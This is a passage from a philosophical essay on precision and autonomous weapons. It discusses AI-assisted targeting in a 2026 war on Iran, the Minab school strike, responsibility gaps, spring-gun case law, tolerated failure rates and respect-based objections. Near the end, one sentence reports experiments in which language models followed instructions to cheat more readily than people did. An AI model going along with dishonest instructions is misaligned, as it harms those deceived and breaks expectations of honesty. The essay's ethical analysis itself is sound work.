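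If the officers are right, their approval was often nominal, and these harms were autonomous as well as imprecise. Who would be to blame is a question about autonomy. The reported practice was imprecise at all three layers, so its defenders can't appeal to the argument that armies should use whichever weapon spares more bystanders, which counts against using unguided bombs.

### The Minab school and Project Maven

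The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. A Pentagon official cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* said the system also identified which unit could best strike a target and proposed ways of attacking. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

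One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk, a guided cruise missile. In March a preliminary US military investigation found the United States responsible. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

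It is not clear how much AI contributed to the Minab school strike. O'Connor mentions press reports that blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites sources who said that human analysts had probably put the compound on a target list compiled over decades. Analysts missed new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images. They also missed public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) describes a July CNN report that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the Pentagon's own targeting software displayed alerts. If CNN's report is accurate, officials overrode software that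 had correctly identified a problem.

These reports support Suchman's distinction but don't show that a machine chose the school. They also suggest that software could improve selection. Albergotti notes that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm and so don't get them. He also warned that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that simply copies current methods can speed up such errors.

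A case from 2019 came to light in 2026. During the raid that killed the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, image-recognition software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander ordered an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the three men inside as labourers on their way home from an olive press. The attack killed two of them, and the third lost an arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. On Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but that doesn't establish that anyone may attack it.

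Figures for Maven's performance should be read with the same care. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then, but the figures measure only whether it can recognise an object, and even excellent recognition would not have saved the men in the car. Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. Outsiders can't show that it caused the rise in civilian deaths either, because the number of American strikes in Iraq and Syria that used its algorithms is still classified.

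### More strikes that each seem permissible

Precision could increase the total number of bystanders who die, even if an army always selects its targets correctly. Suppose an army has 500 possible targets. A hundred are important enough to justify four bystander deaths each, and the other 400 would justify only one each. With a weapon that kills four bystanders per strike, the army may attack only the 100 more important targets, and 400 bystanders die. If it then gets a weapon that kills one bystander per strike, all 500 targets pass the test of proportionality, and attacking them all kills 500 bystanders.

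Each strike now kills 75 percent fewer bystanders, but total bystander deaths have risen by 25 percent. The casualty argument about remote weapons was similar, except that the extra operations resulted from the attackers' safety rather than from the proportionality rule itself. Because the rule is the cause here, total deaths could rise even if the attackers were in as much danger as before.

The higher death toll isn't obviously wrong. The new weapon saves 300 people near the important targets but kills 400 near the lesser ones. If destroying each lesser target is worth a bystander's life, the army has good reason to accept the higher total. Anyone who objects has to explain why the extra strikes are impermissible even though they seem permissible.

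Commanders might overestimate the importance of minor targets. The value of each target might also fall as the army destroys more of them. If an enemy has 50 fuel depots and can fight with five, destroying the first few achieves little, and so does destroying the rest once the enemy can no longer fight. A commander who assessed each depot as though it were the only one could approve every strike and badly misjudge their total value.

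The war in Iran offers some support for this worry. In July the American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", but Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Perhaps many of the strikes achieved less than commanders expected. But they may also have prevented some Iranian attacks, and fast planning software contributed at least as much as precise weapons to the pace of the campaign.

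Promises of precision may also make the public less wary. Van der Linden argues that American officials' repeated claims about drones' precision ended the public's already weak concern about civilian deaths. If he is right, people may accept a campaign because each strike sounds precise, without asking how many strikes there are.

The objection has little force against the commando. Her pistol kills no bystanders, so proportionality would let her shoot even very minor targets. But she can reach only so many cafés, and somebody may shoot back. Precision raises the total only if an army can also find targets quickly and strike them with little effort or risk. One of Abraham's sources said, "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy." The increase therefore seems to depend on precision and automated target-finding together.

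### Killing people by name

Soldiers in an ordinary battle may shoot at anyone in the enemy's uniform who hasn't surrendered. With good intelligence and a precise weapon, an army can instead draw up a list of names and kill the people on it. Critics say that this turns war into execution without trial. A uniformed soldier can be a target without having done anything wrong, but a man on a list is there because an official reached a conclusion about his conduct, which he had no chance to dispute.

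McMahan would resist the comparison with execution. According to van der Linden, McMahan thinks that killing a terrorist who is planning an attack is morally like killing a sleeping soldier on the side that started the war. Both the terrorist and the soldier intend to help kill people who have done nothing to deserve it, and others are permitted to stop them. On this view, people are put on a target list because they pose a threat, not as punishment.

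Van der Linden replies that a terrorist, unlike a sleeping soldier, isn't easy to identify. That is true, but it changes the objection into one about correct selection. A uniform largely shows who is a target, and without one, officials have to decide for themselves, often in secret. Suchman adds that they have loosened the standard. She says the United States now treats someone as an imminent threat because of his associations, without evidence that anyone has planned a particular attack.

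There is also an argument for using lists of named targets. Conscripts are lawful targets even if they do not want to fight, while the leaders who sent them may be far from the front. If an army could win by killing ten commanders instead of ten thousand conscripts, choosing to kill the conscripts seems hard to justify. But killing commanders may not end a war, since someone usually replaces them.

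Real campaigns can target people less individually than the word "list" suggests. In Pakistan the United States often carried out signature strikes, which target men who fit the profile of a militant. According to figures that van der Linden cites, by October 2014 researchers had named only 703 of the 2,379 people killed there, and had identified 295 of those 703 as members of an armed group. If the reports about Lavender are accurate, its list of 37,000 names was much the same, because it named people who fit a profile, and the 20 seconds spent on each person was too little for careful consideration.

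Choosing a named target also encourages repeated attempts. American drones tried several times to kill Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban. In June 2009 they struck a funeral he was supposedly attending, killing dozens of militants and as many as 50 civilians. Another strike killed him that August. A fair account of the harm done in the effort to kill him would include the deaths at the funeral.

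Everything that troubles people about kill lists, including the secrecy and the lack of a hearing, also applies when a commando does the killing. States were assassinating people by name long before they had drones. If killing by name is wrong, it is wrong at any distance, even when a human makes the decision.

### Surveillance before the killing

Van der Linden thinks the long surveillance before a drone killing is what most clearly makes it wrong in itself. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's principle that an attacker may target the threat someone poses but not the person. A drone crew may watch a man for weeks and come to know his home and family. "We know their patterns like we know our neighbors' patterns," said William Tart, a US Air Force colonel and drone pilot. Van der Linden argues that a crew that kills the man while he goes about his everyday life is attacking him as a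 person rather than the threat he poses.

Van der Linden's main example is again Mehsud, who had kidney trouble. When the missile struck, Mehsud was on a roof with his family, receiving an intravenous drip. Van der Linden accepts that Mehsud was responsible for many wrongful deaths. He also says that killing him by drone would not have been inherently immoral if Mehsud had been meeting his lieutenants or visiting a bomb laboratory.

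Van der Linden gives his own close-range case. A soldier hides behind the slatted doors of a closet in an enemy officer's bedroom. For hours he watches the officer toss and turn, go to the bathroom, smoke and fall asleep again. Then he steps out and shoots him. The scene is disturbing even though it involves neither distance nor a machine.

But the officer had been watched for hours and was harmless when he died, and we can vary the two facts separately. Suppose the hidden soldier waits until morning and shoots the officer as he picks up the phone to order an attack. Van der Linden would presumably allow this, since he would allow killing Mehsud in the bomb laboratory however long the crew had watched. So he can't think surveillance is enough to make a killing wrong. Now suppose a second soldier enters the bedroom and shoots the sleeping officer at once. If this is just as bad as shooting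 him after hours of watching, surveillance adds nothing, and the real complaint is about killing people who are asleep, ill or in mourning.

Van der Linden's best option is to claim that surveillance makes killing someone worse only if the target is harmless at the time. He suggests something like this when he discusses Walzer's examples of soldiers who refused to shoot an enemy who was bathing or holding up his trousers. Walzer regards those refusals as acts of kindness that morality did not require. Van der Linden replies that the soldiers only glimpsed the enemy's humanity, while a drone crew sees it for a long time.

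It's hard to see why the length of time should matter so much. The bathing soldier was just as human before anyone noticed him. And if the wrong depends on what the killer has seen, an army could avoid it by having analysts watch the target and give only coordinates to whoever fires. That would be no better for the man on the roof, and it would remove a last chance to notice a mistake.

A more modest version of the objection seems right. An army that has learned a man's routine in detail through surveillance may know when he is alone, or when someone could arrest him, so it has less excuse for killing him among his relatives. The wrong is ignoring what the surveillance revealed, and a commando who had followed her target for a month could commit it too.

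Watching does not always improve the choice of target, either. Matt Martin, one of the first American pilots to fly armed drones in combat, wrote in his memoir that he became suspicious of everyone. He once watched men smoking in a park in Sadr City, in Baghdad, and kept hoping that one of them would pull out a rocket launcher. The crew in Kabul watched for eight hours, and what they saw strengthened a false belief.

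Surveillance also harms people who are not targets. Van der Linden points out that people in Pakistan's tribal areas could often hear the drones and knew that a mistake might kill them at any moment. He therefore calls drones indiscriminate in their psychological effect, however accurate their missiles. This is a strong objection, because the fear is itself a harm that death counts omit. The fear does not depend on the operator's distance, since armed patrols on every street could frighten a town in the same way. Quieter drones might reduce the fear without reducing the number of people killed by mistake.

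## Autonomy and who answers for the harm

After the Kabul strike, the inspector general could ask who had watched the car, who had taken its driver for a bomber and who had ordered the missile. If a machine had picked out the car by itself, he would have had nobody to ask about that choice. Some philosophers think nobody could fairly be blamed in such a case, which would leave a responsibility gap.

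### Where the gap is supposed to come from

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) is mostly about lifts, medical software and robot pets. It starts from the common view that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose. The operator of an ordinary machine has control because she can learn from its manual what it will do. She is therefore responsible for using it, but the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

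Machines that learn don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that films the ground it covers and records how hard each stretch was to cross. When it meets similar ground, it uses the record to decide whether to go around. Then it drives into a hole. The operator on Earth didn't command this, and the programmer's algorithm was suitable and free of mistakes, but the rover acted on experience it had gathered after landing. Some machines also learn by trial and error while in use, so their makers cannot remove every error in advance. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly responsible for what they do. He thinks giving them up is unrealistic, so morality and law must find a way to deal with this gap in responsibility.

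The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that armies should give them up. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, describes an aircraft with no crew whose software deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no error about who they are. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes.
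2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the weapon has learned to make choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because her orders influence the weapon's choices but do not determine them.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

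Few people want to hold a machine responsible, so most of the dispute concerns the commander and the opening premise. Sparrow defends that premise by arguing that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them without anyone taking responsibility, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

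Sparrow also requires an "autonomous" machine to act on reasons and goals that are in some sense its own, not just to act without a human decision. He thinks missiles that merely pursue a target raise no new ethical questions. A tripwire has no goals but still removes the human decision, so if removing that decision were enough to open a responsibility gap, tripwires would open one too.

### The spring gun

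A spring gun is a loaded gun that its owner rigs to a door or tripwire so that an intruder sets it off. Nobody picks the victim, and nobody decides to shoot at the moment it fires.

In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), an English court excused a landowner who had set such guns. A man who knew the guns were there was gathering nuts in a wood when he trod on a wire and a gun wounded him. The judges agreed that the landowner could not lawfully have shot him in person. But one of them, Justice Holroyd, reasoned that the man had fired the gun himself. If the owner had been present and able to prevent the injury, it might have counted as the owner's act, but he was away and could do nothing. Arguments for a responsibility gap include a similar point about programmers and commanders, who cannot intervene when the weapon fires.

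The Supreme Court of Connecticut rejected this reasoning in 1840 in *Johnson v. Patterson*, a case about a man who had scattered poisoned meal on his land to kill a neighbour's fowls. The court observed that a trespasser who treads on a spring gun's wire hopes to escape injury, whereas the person who set the gun meant to injure him. It also found it absurd that an owner would be guilty if he came back and watched the fowls eat but innocent if he stayed away. It objected too that a spring gun kills "without the interposition of any intelligent being" and so treats a poacher and a lost, insane wanderer alike. Critics of autonomous weapons still make this last objection, which is about selecting the right target.

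English judges took a different view in *Bird v Holbrook* (1828). Holbrook grew valuable tulips in a garden about a mile from his home. After a theft, he set a spring gun there without a warning. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Bird v. Holbrook*, the gun injured a nineteen-year-old who had gone in after an escaped peafowl. The court held Holbrook liable. Justice Burrough said, "No man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly." The missing warning mattered to the decision, so the case leaves open whether a sign would have excused Holbrook.

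The best-known American case is the Supreme Court of Iowa's *Katko v. Briney* (1971). Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse several miles from their home. After ten years of break-ins, they fixed a shotgun to a bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at his wife's suggestion. Marvin Katko came to steal old bottles and jars, and when he opened the door, the gun blew away part of his leg. A jury awarded him $20,000 for his injuries and $10,000 to punish the Brineys, and the court upheld the verdict. Under a legal authority the court quoted, even a warning would not have protected the Brineys, since an owner cannot gain a right to maim people by announcing that he will do it.

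One judge dissented, partly because the Brineys said they had only wanted to scare intruders. He thought the jury should have decided whether they intended to shoot anyone. But even his view depends on what the Brineys intended when they set the gun. Nobody in the case suggested they might be innocent because no person had pulled the trigger.

The jury made the Brineys pay and also blamed them, finding that they had acted with malice and reckless disregard for others. The court listed cases in which owners had faced criminal liability, including one in which a spring gun killed a policeman who opened the unlocked door of a shoe repair shop. Iowa has since made it a crime merely to set a spring gun that could seriously injure someone, under the Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017).

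Court rulings don't settle moral questions, but the reasoning here seems right. The Brineys had control when they loaded and aimed the gun, and they foresaw what would happen to anyone who opened the door. Someone is therefore still responsible when nobody makes a decision at the moment of harm, as long as someone made an earlier decision that covers it. Distance makes no difference either, since the Brineys would have been just as responsible if they had been asleep in the next room.

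Sparrow says of landmines that nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who dies. The Brineys didn't choose Katko either, but they were prepared to injure whoever came, and that hardly excuses injuring him.

### Adding unpredictability

Suppose the Brineys' gun had been so old that it fired only one time in ten. They couldn't have predicted whether it would hit Katko, but if it did, they would still be to blame, because they knowingly exposed him to the risk.

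In another version of the case, the owner replaces the wire with a camera and software meant to fire only at armed intruders who threaten someone's life. In tests, the system wrongly fires at one harmless visitor in a thousand. It shoots a boy with a fishing rod. The owner could not have known that it would shoot this boy, but he knew that if enough people came, it would eventually shoot someone harmless. Artillery is similar, and Sparrow accepts that a commander answers for shells that land off target.

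In the final case, the software goes on learning after the owner installs it. A year later, it treats people who walk quickly as attackers, and it shoots a postman. If the owner knew that the software would change in ways nobody had tested and left it connected to a loaded gun, he was reckless, even if he didn't foresee the danger to postmen in particular. But if thorough tests had given him excellent reason to think that no such change could happen, he seems unlucky rather than reckless. Then there does seem to be a responsibility gap, at least if the programmers and testers were equally careful.

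Unpredictability therefore creates a responsibility gap only if the people who built and used the machine took proper care and had no good reason to expect that kind of harm. Matthias's example of a lift that learns obscures this. The lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted that particular wait, but anyone who sells a lift that learns by trial and error can predict that some people will wait too long. Matthias allows in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point, when for weapons it is the main one. As people learn more about how these machines fail, fewer failures will count as unforeseeable.

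Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers rather than resting his case on unpredictability. A child assassin might be a more reliable way to kill someone than a bomb, but the adults who send the child don't control what the child does, and the child is too young to be fully responsible. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed in central Africa. They accept that a responsibility gap can arise when nobody has armed the children and sent them out to kill. For example, perhaps nobody was fully responsible when two ten-year-olds murdered the toddler James Bulger in England in 1993, if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it.

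This is a good reply, but it may not fully satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone to be responsible for the decision to kill. A pilot who bombed surrendering soldiers to avoid having to guard them would be guilty of a war crime. A commander who sent out a badly tested machine that did the same would be guilty of carelessness, which may not amount to responsibility for the decision to kill them.

### Tolerated failure rates

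Simpson and Müller think the more important question is how often such weapons should be allowed to fail. They begin with the example of a bridge. If a seven-ton lorry breaks a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge meets a sensible standard and collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, nobody is to blame, because building a stronger bridge would have wasted resources that could do more good elsewhere.

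For some products, only statistics can show whether they meet the standard. If regulators accept that one patient in a thousand will hallucinate after taking a malaria drug, one hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug fails the standard. Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to weapons. If the right standard allows a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants, and the makers and commanders keep to it, nobody is to blame for that civilian's death. Morality doesn't always require a guarantee that a machine will make no errors, though Matthias dismissed statistics of this kind because they don't provide one.

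They set two conditions on the standard. An army with autonomous weapons must impose a lower risk of unjust death on enemy civilians than an all-human army does, and that risk must also be as low as the technology allows.

Someone might still object that the weapons make the army's own soldiers safe and leave the remaining risk to foreign civilians. Simpson and Müller answer with an example they develop from the philosopher James Lenman. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. A government can adopt one of four policies.

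| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but seems unfair, because it makes a million people five times less safe for the sake of the others. G is unequal too, but it makes everyone safer. H would be fairer than G, but no autonomous weapon could offer anything like it, because the soldiers the weapon replaces would face no risk and civilians would always face some. Simpson and Müller conclude that weapons meeting their conditions are like G and impose risk fairly. They don't claim this makes the weapons acceptable overall, because the weapons might, for example, make war too likely.

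An average can hide a policy like F. Suppose autonomous weapons kill half as many civilians as soldiers do, but mistake shepherds with rifles for fighters much more often. The average risk to civilians falls, but the risk to shepherds rises. To rule this out, the weapons would have to make each group of civilians safer, which would be much harder to test. Voters can also remove a government that allows weak bridges, but enemy civilians cannot vote on how many of them a weapon may kill by mistake. Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold states to account, which would help if states complied.

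They reply that there doesn't always have to be someone to blame for a death like the civilian's. Sparrow already accepts this about accidents, so the two sides disagree about whether failures count as accidents when an army has approved their rate in advance. The failures don't quite seem to be accidents, because somebody approved the rate. That person may be blameless, but the civilian's family can fairly ask them to justify the decision.

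### Commanders and consent in advance

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is guilty if she knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that the doctrine could never apply to a fully autonomous weapon. A robot lacks the mental states that crimes require, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

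That seems right about the doctrine, but it treats the weapon as a soldier. If the weapon is more like a spring gun, the commander is the person who set it, and her guilt does not depend on anyone else's crime. Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* similarly argues that our existing moral understanding of war is enough to determine who is to blame. Müller's *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* goes further, claiming that these weapons would make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. But neither argument makes a careful commander guilty of a war crime she did not intend and could not have foreseen. Human Rights Watch makes the same point about programmers.

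Perhaps commanders could accept responsibility beforehand. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the directives in which patients set out what doctors may do if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would set out what a system may do in situations that unfold too fast or too slowly for people to follow. They would first work through its behaviour in simulations that slow down a cyber defence system's instant reactions or speed up an uneventful submarine patrol.

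The preparation may be more valuable than the signature. A commander who has watched a system fail in a hundred simulations can't say later that she had no idea it might fail. But Devitt herself holds that people are not morally responsible for outcomes they could not have foreseen, and she acknowledges that such a contract may not fully explain behaviour that nobody designed. Signing a form can't make a commander responsible for such outcomes. If a mother offered to serve her son's prison sentence and a court allowed it, she still would not be guilty of his crime. Sparrow worried that it would be unfair to punish officers for what machines do. Their consent makes punishment less unfair, but it doesn't make them culpable. The medical comparison is also weaker than it looks, because patients accept risks to themselves, while commanders would be accepting risks to other people.

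### Paying and being to blame

Under strict liability, someone must pay for a harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Governments could make armies or manufacturers strictly liable for what their machines do. Victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless, and whoever had to pay would have a reason to build safer machines.

A more limited California law, Civil Code section 1714.46, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to the law firm Baker Botts, some AI developers had tried to use this defence. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the law, which her office announced in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

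The law applies the lesson of the spring gun to software, so defendants can no longer defend themselves by arguing that no person made the decision. This rules out the bad argument for a responsibility gap. But the law doesn't impose strict liability. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, as could the owner whose gun unforeseeably learned to shoot postmen. The better argument for a gap, which rests on unforeseeable harm, is therefore unaffected.

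Even full strict liability would settle only who pays. Simpson and Müller note that a drug company may owe compensation to a patient who suffers a rare side effect, although it was right to sell the drug and did nothing blameworthy. Compensation can cover hospital bills and lost wages, but a widow doesn't learn from it whether anyone wronged her husband, which is part of what Sparrow thinks she is entitled to know. The Australian government refunded people whom its automated Robodebt scheme had wrongly billed, but the refunds didn't settle who was to blame. Victims of war may not even get money. The US military rejected the claim of the labourer who lost an arm during the Baghdadi raid, even though a human commander had ordered the attack.

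### Many people who each do a little

A loss may be nobody's responsibility even if a person operates the machine throughout. Matthias describes a rover that a technician steers from Earth before he introduces one that learns. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. He calls this an accident rather than a responsibility gap, but the technician lacks the same control and foresight that programmers lack in his other examples.

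Gaps can also arise because too many people are involved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) discusses the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Because of a software fault, the machine displayed that no dose had been delivered when one had, so technicians gave another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum uses the case to illustrate "the problem of many hands". So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to tell which of them were responsible.

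In that case, some individuals may have been responsible, and the difficulty was finding them. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody did enough wrong. Suppose five analysts must each review a proposed target. Each gives it slightly less attention than they should, because four others will also review it. All five miss the sign that says "school", and a hundred children die. None of the analysts seems careless enough to answer for a hundred deaths. The reported errors behind the Minab strike may have been partly like this, although the officials who reportedly ignored warnings would have more to answer for.

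No machine decides anything in the case of the five analysts, so giving up autonomous weapons would not prevent such gaps. As with the spring gun, the best response is to look for whoever set up the arrangement. If a senior officer designed the review and knew that people tend to rely on each other, she may be more responsible than any of the analysts. But she may instead have inherited the procedure from someone who retired years ago. Autonomy can make the problem worse because it adds people who label data, write code and run tests, most of whom will never hear about a particular strike.

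### The person who signs

Organisations can also hide a gap in responsibility by blaming someone who had little control. Elish compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading that operators used instead misled them into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored earlier problems with the filter whose blockage started the accident.

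Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot wrongly raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The angle became so extreme that the computer treated its readings as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. News reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

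Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly in the immediate aftermath of a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 overdoses became public only after months of inquiries, and the press blamed the computer. She studies how the public and the press assign blame, so her cases don't show how often courts make the same mistake. She also doesn't say that the operators did nothing wrong.

Nominal approval creates the same danger. The officers who reportedly checked Lavender's names had too little time to judge them, but their approval was the most visible human act before the bomb fell. An officer who knew the check was a sham and could have refused is to blame for taking part, but whoever gave the officers so little time is more to blame for the wrong names they approved.

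Sparrow thought that human approval might solve his problem for a while. But he noted that a fighter pilot may depend on software that labels each aircraft on the screen as friend or foe. If the label is wrong, knowing that the pilot decided to fire isn't enough to establish who should answer for the death. Requiring a human to approve every strike could even make matters worse, because investigators would always have a name on the form and might look no further. They would need to ask whether that person had the time and information to judge the target and the authority to say no.

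## Autonomy and respect for the person harmed

Many people would think it wrong for an army to let a machine kill, even if the machine attacked only lawful targets and made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, and a named general answered for everything it did. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called such weapons "morally repugnant" in 2019 and made no exception for accurate ones. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) warns that statements like this may rest on disgust, which is a poor guide to ethics. But several philosophers have tried to find a reason behind the disgust.

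### Killing as a relation between people

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, concedes more to defenders of autonomous weapons than most critics do. He thinks a machine used under water, in air combat or in a marked zone that civilians have left might reliably tell military targets from civilian ones, perhaps better than people can. His objection therefore has to apply even to a machine that selects its targets correctly.

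Sparrow bases this argument on the work of Thomas Nagel, which van der Linden also used in his argument about surveillance. Nagel held that whatever we do to someone intentionally, even in war, we must aim at him "as a subject", someone who could recognise what others are doing to him and why. A soldier who shoots at an enemy rifleman can meet this standard because she is responding to what he is doing, and she would also have to respond if he threw down his rifle. Sparrow thinks the rule against attacking civilians rests on this kind of relation, because an attacker who asks whether someone has a right not to be attacked is already treating him as a person. If a machine picks the target, nobody asks whether that person has such a right.

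This objection differs from the complaint about a responsibility gap, because a general could accept full blame for a man's death without ever having considered whether the man should die.

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that Sparrow may have missed Nagel's point. They read Nagel as concerned with the attacker's grounds for choosing the victim. An attack respects the victim if it responds to something he chose to do, such as becoming a soldier, but not if it responds to his ethnicity or to his happening to be in the area. A machine that attacked only armed soldiers could pass this test, while a human bomber crew that flattened a whole district would fail it.

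### Whom soldiers allow to kill them

Skerker and colleagues begin their own argument by asking why soldiers may kill each other at all. Their answer goes roughly like this:

1. Everyone has a right that others not kill them.
2. People who enlist give up part of this right to enemy soldiers who follow the rules of war, and gain a matching permission in return.
3. Only someone capable of having duties can hold such a permission, and that requires understanding what a life is worth to the person living it.
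4. A machine cannot understand this, because it has no projects of its own and no sense that it will die.
5. An officer cannot pass her permission on to something that could not hold it.
6. So an officer who sends a machine to kill soldiers wrongs them, even if it makes no mistakes.

They compare the officer to an accountant. A client who lets her accountant read her financial papers has not agreed to let the accountant send them to another firm.

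Unlike Kahn's argument about mutual risk, this one doesn't require the two sides to endanger each other. A missile officer on a submarine is still permitted to fire because he can think about the gravity of what he is doing, even if he never sees the results. An army of trained dogs, of children or of sadists who cannot see their enemies as valuable would wrong its victims in the same way, so the argument doesn't simply favour human beings.

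The argument has some large gaps. It covers only volunteers, and Skerker and colleagues leave aside the more complicated case of conscripts, who do much of the fighting in many wars. It also assumes that soldiers lose their protection by giving it up. McMahan and many others think people lose it through the threats they pose, in which case it matters much less who or what stops them. Suppose soldiers are murdering the people of a village, and the only defence left is an autonomous gun. The murderers never agreed to let a machine shoot them, but it's hard to believe that the gun therefore wrongs them. Skerker and colleagues could reply that murderers have broken the rules of war and fall outside the agreement. But then the objection no longer covers all killing by machine.

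Skerker and colleagues mainly want to explain why the idea of a robot killing people horrifies so many. They take no position on whether their objection outweighs the lives a machine might save, and one of the three admits to finding death by robot no more horrifying than death by terrorist.

### Reasons and second thoughts

Purves and Jenkins had earlier argued, with Bradley Strawser, that machines cannot kill for the right reasons. As Skerker and colleagues summarise the argument, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness, and machines have none of these. So even a machine that shot only people who threaten others would not be shooting them for that reason. Writers on just war since Augustine have cared about a soldier's motives as well as his conduct.

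But as Skerker and colleagues point out, a machine cannot act for the wrong reasons either, so it doesn't kill out of revenge or racial hatred. If most soldiers in a war act from such motives, anyone who wants to keep bad motives out of killing should welcome the machines.

Leveringhaus thinks that something valuable is lost when nobody can revise the decision to kill at the last moment. In one of Walzer's examples, a soldier held his fire when he saw an enemy running while holding up his trousers, although shooting him would have broken no rule. An autonomous weapon that had already selected the man as a target would have shot him.

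Leveringhaus accepts that this value has limits. The running man had no right to mercy, so the machine would not violate his rights by killing him, and saving enough other lives could justify the loss. Suppose that in a hundred encounters human soldiers spare five enemies they could lawfully have killed, and kill eight civilians by mistake. Machines in the same encounters spare none of the five but kill two civilians. Using the machines would therefore kill five more enemies and six fewer civilians. Leveringhaus could accept that trade if he thought it saved enough lives, but someone who thinks killing by machine violates the enemy soldiers' rights could not accept it just because it saves more lives than it takes.

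Some evidence suggests that people use the chance to refuse. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, human agents refused instructions to cheat far more often than language models did. But a person who reconsiders an order can also do something worse, as when a soldier told to guard a prisoner decides to shoot him.

The argument also applies to some weapons that aren't autonomous, and it doesn't apply to all that are. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a target an hour away may have no way to call it back. The strike isn't autonomous, because she picked the target, but nobody can reconsider it. A sentry gun that picks its own targets and then gives a supervisor a minute to cancel is autonomous, but the supervisor can still reconsider. The important factor seems to be the time between the last chance to prevent the harm and the harm itself. Leveringhaus partly accepts this. He says that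 a bomber pilot must at least decide to press the button, but also that many established weapons may be more troubling than people assume.

### Tool or agent

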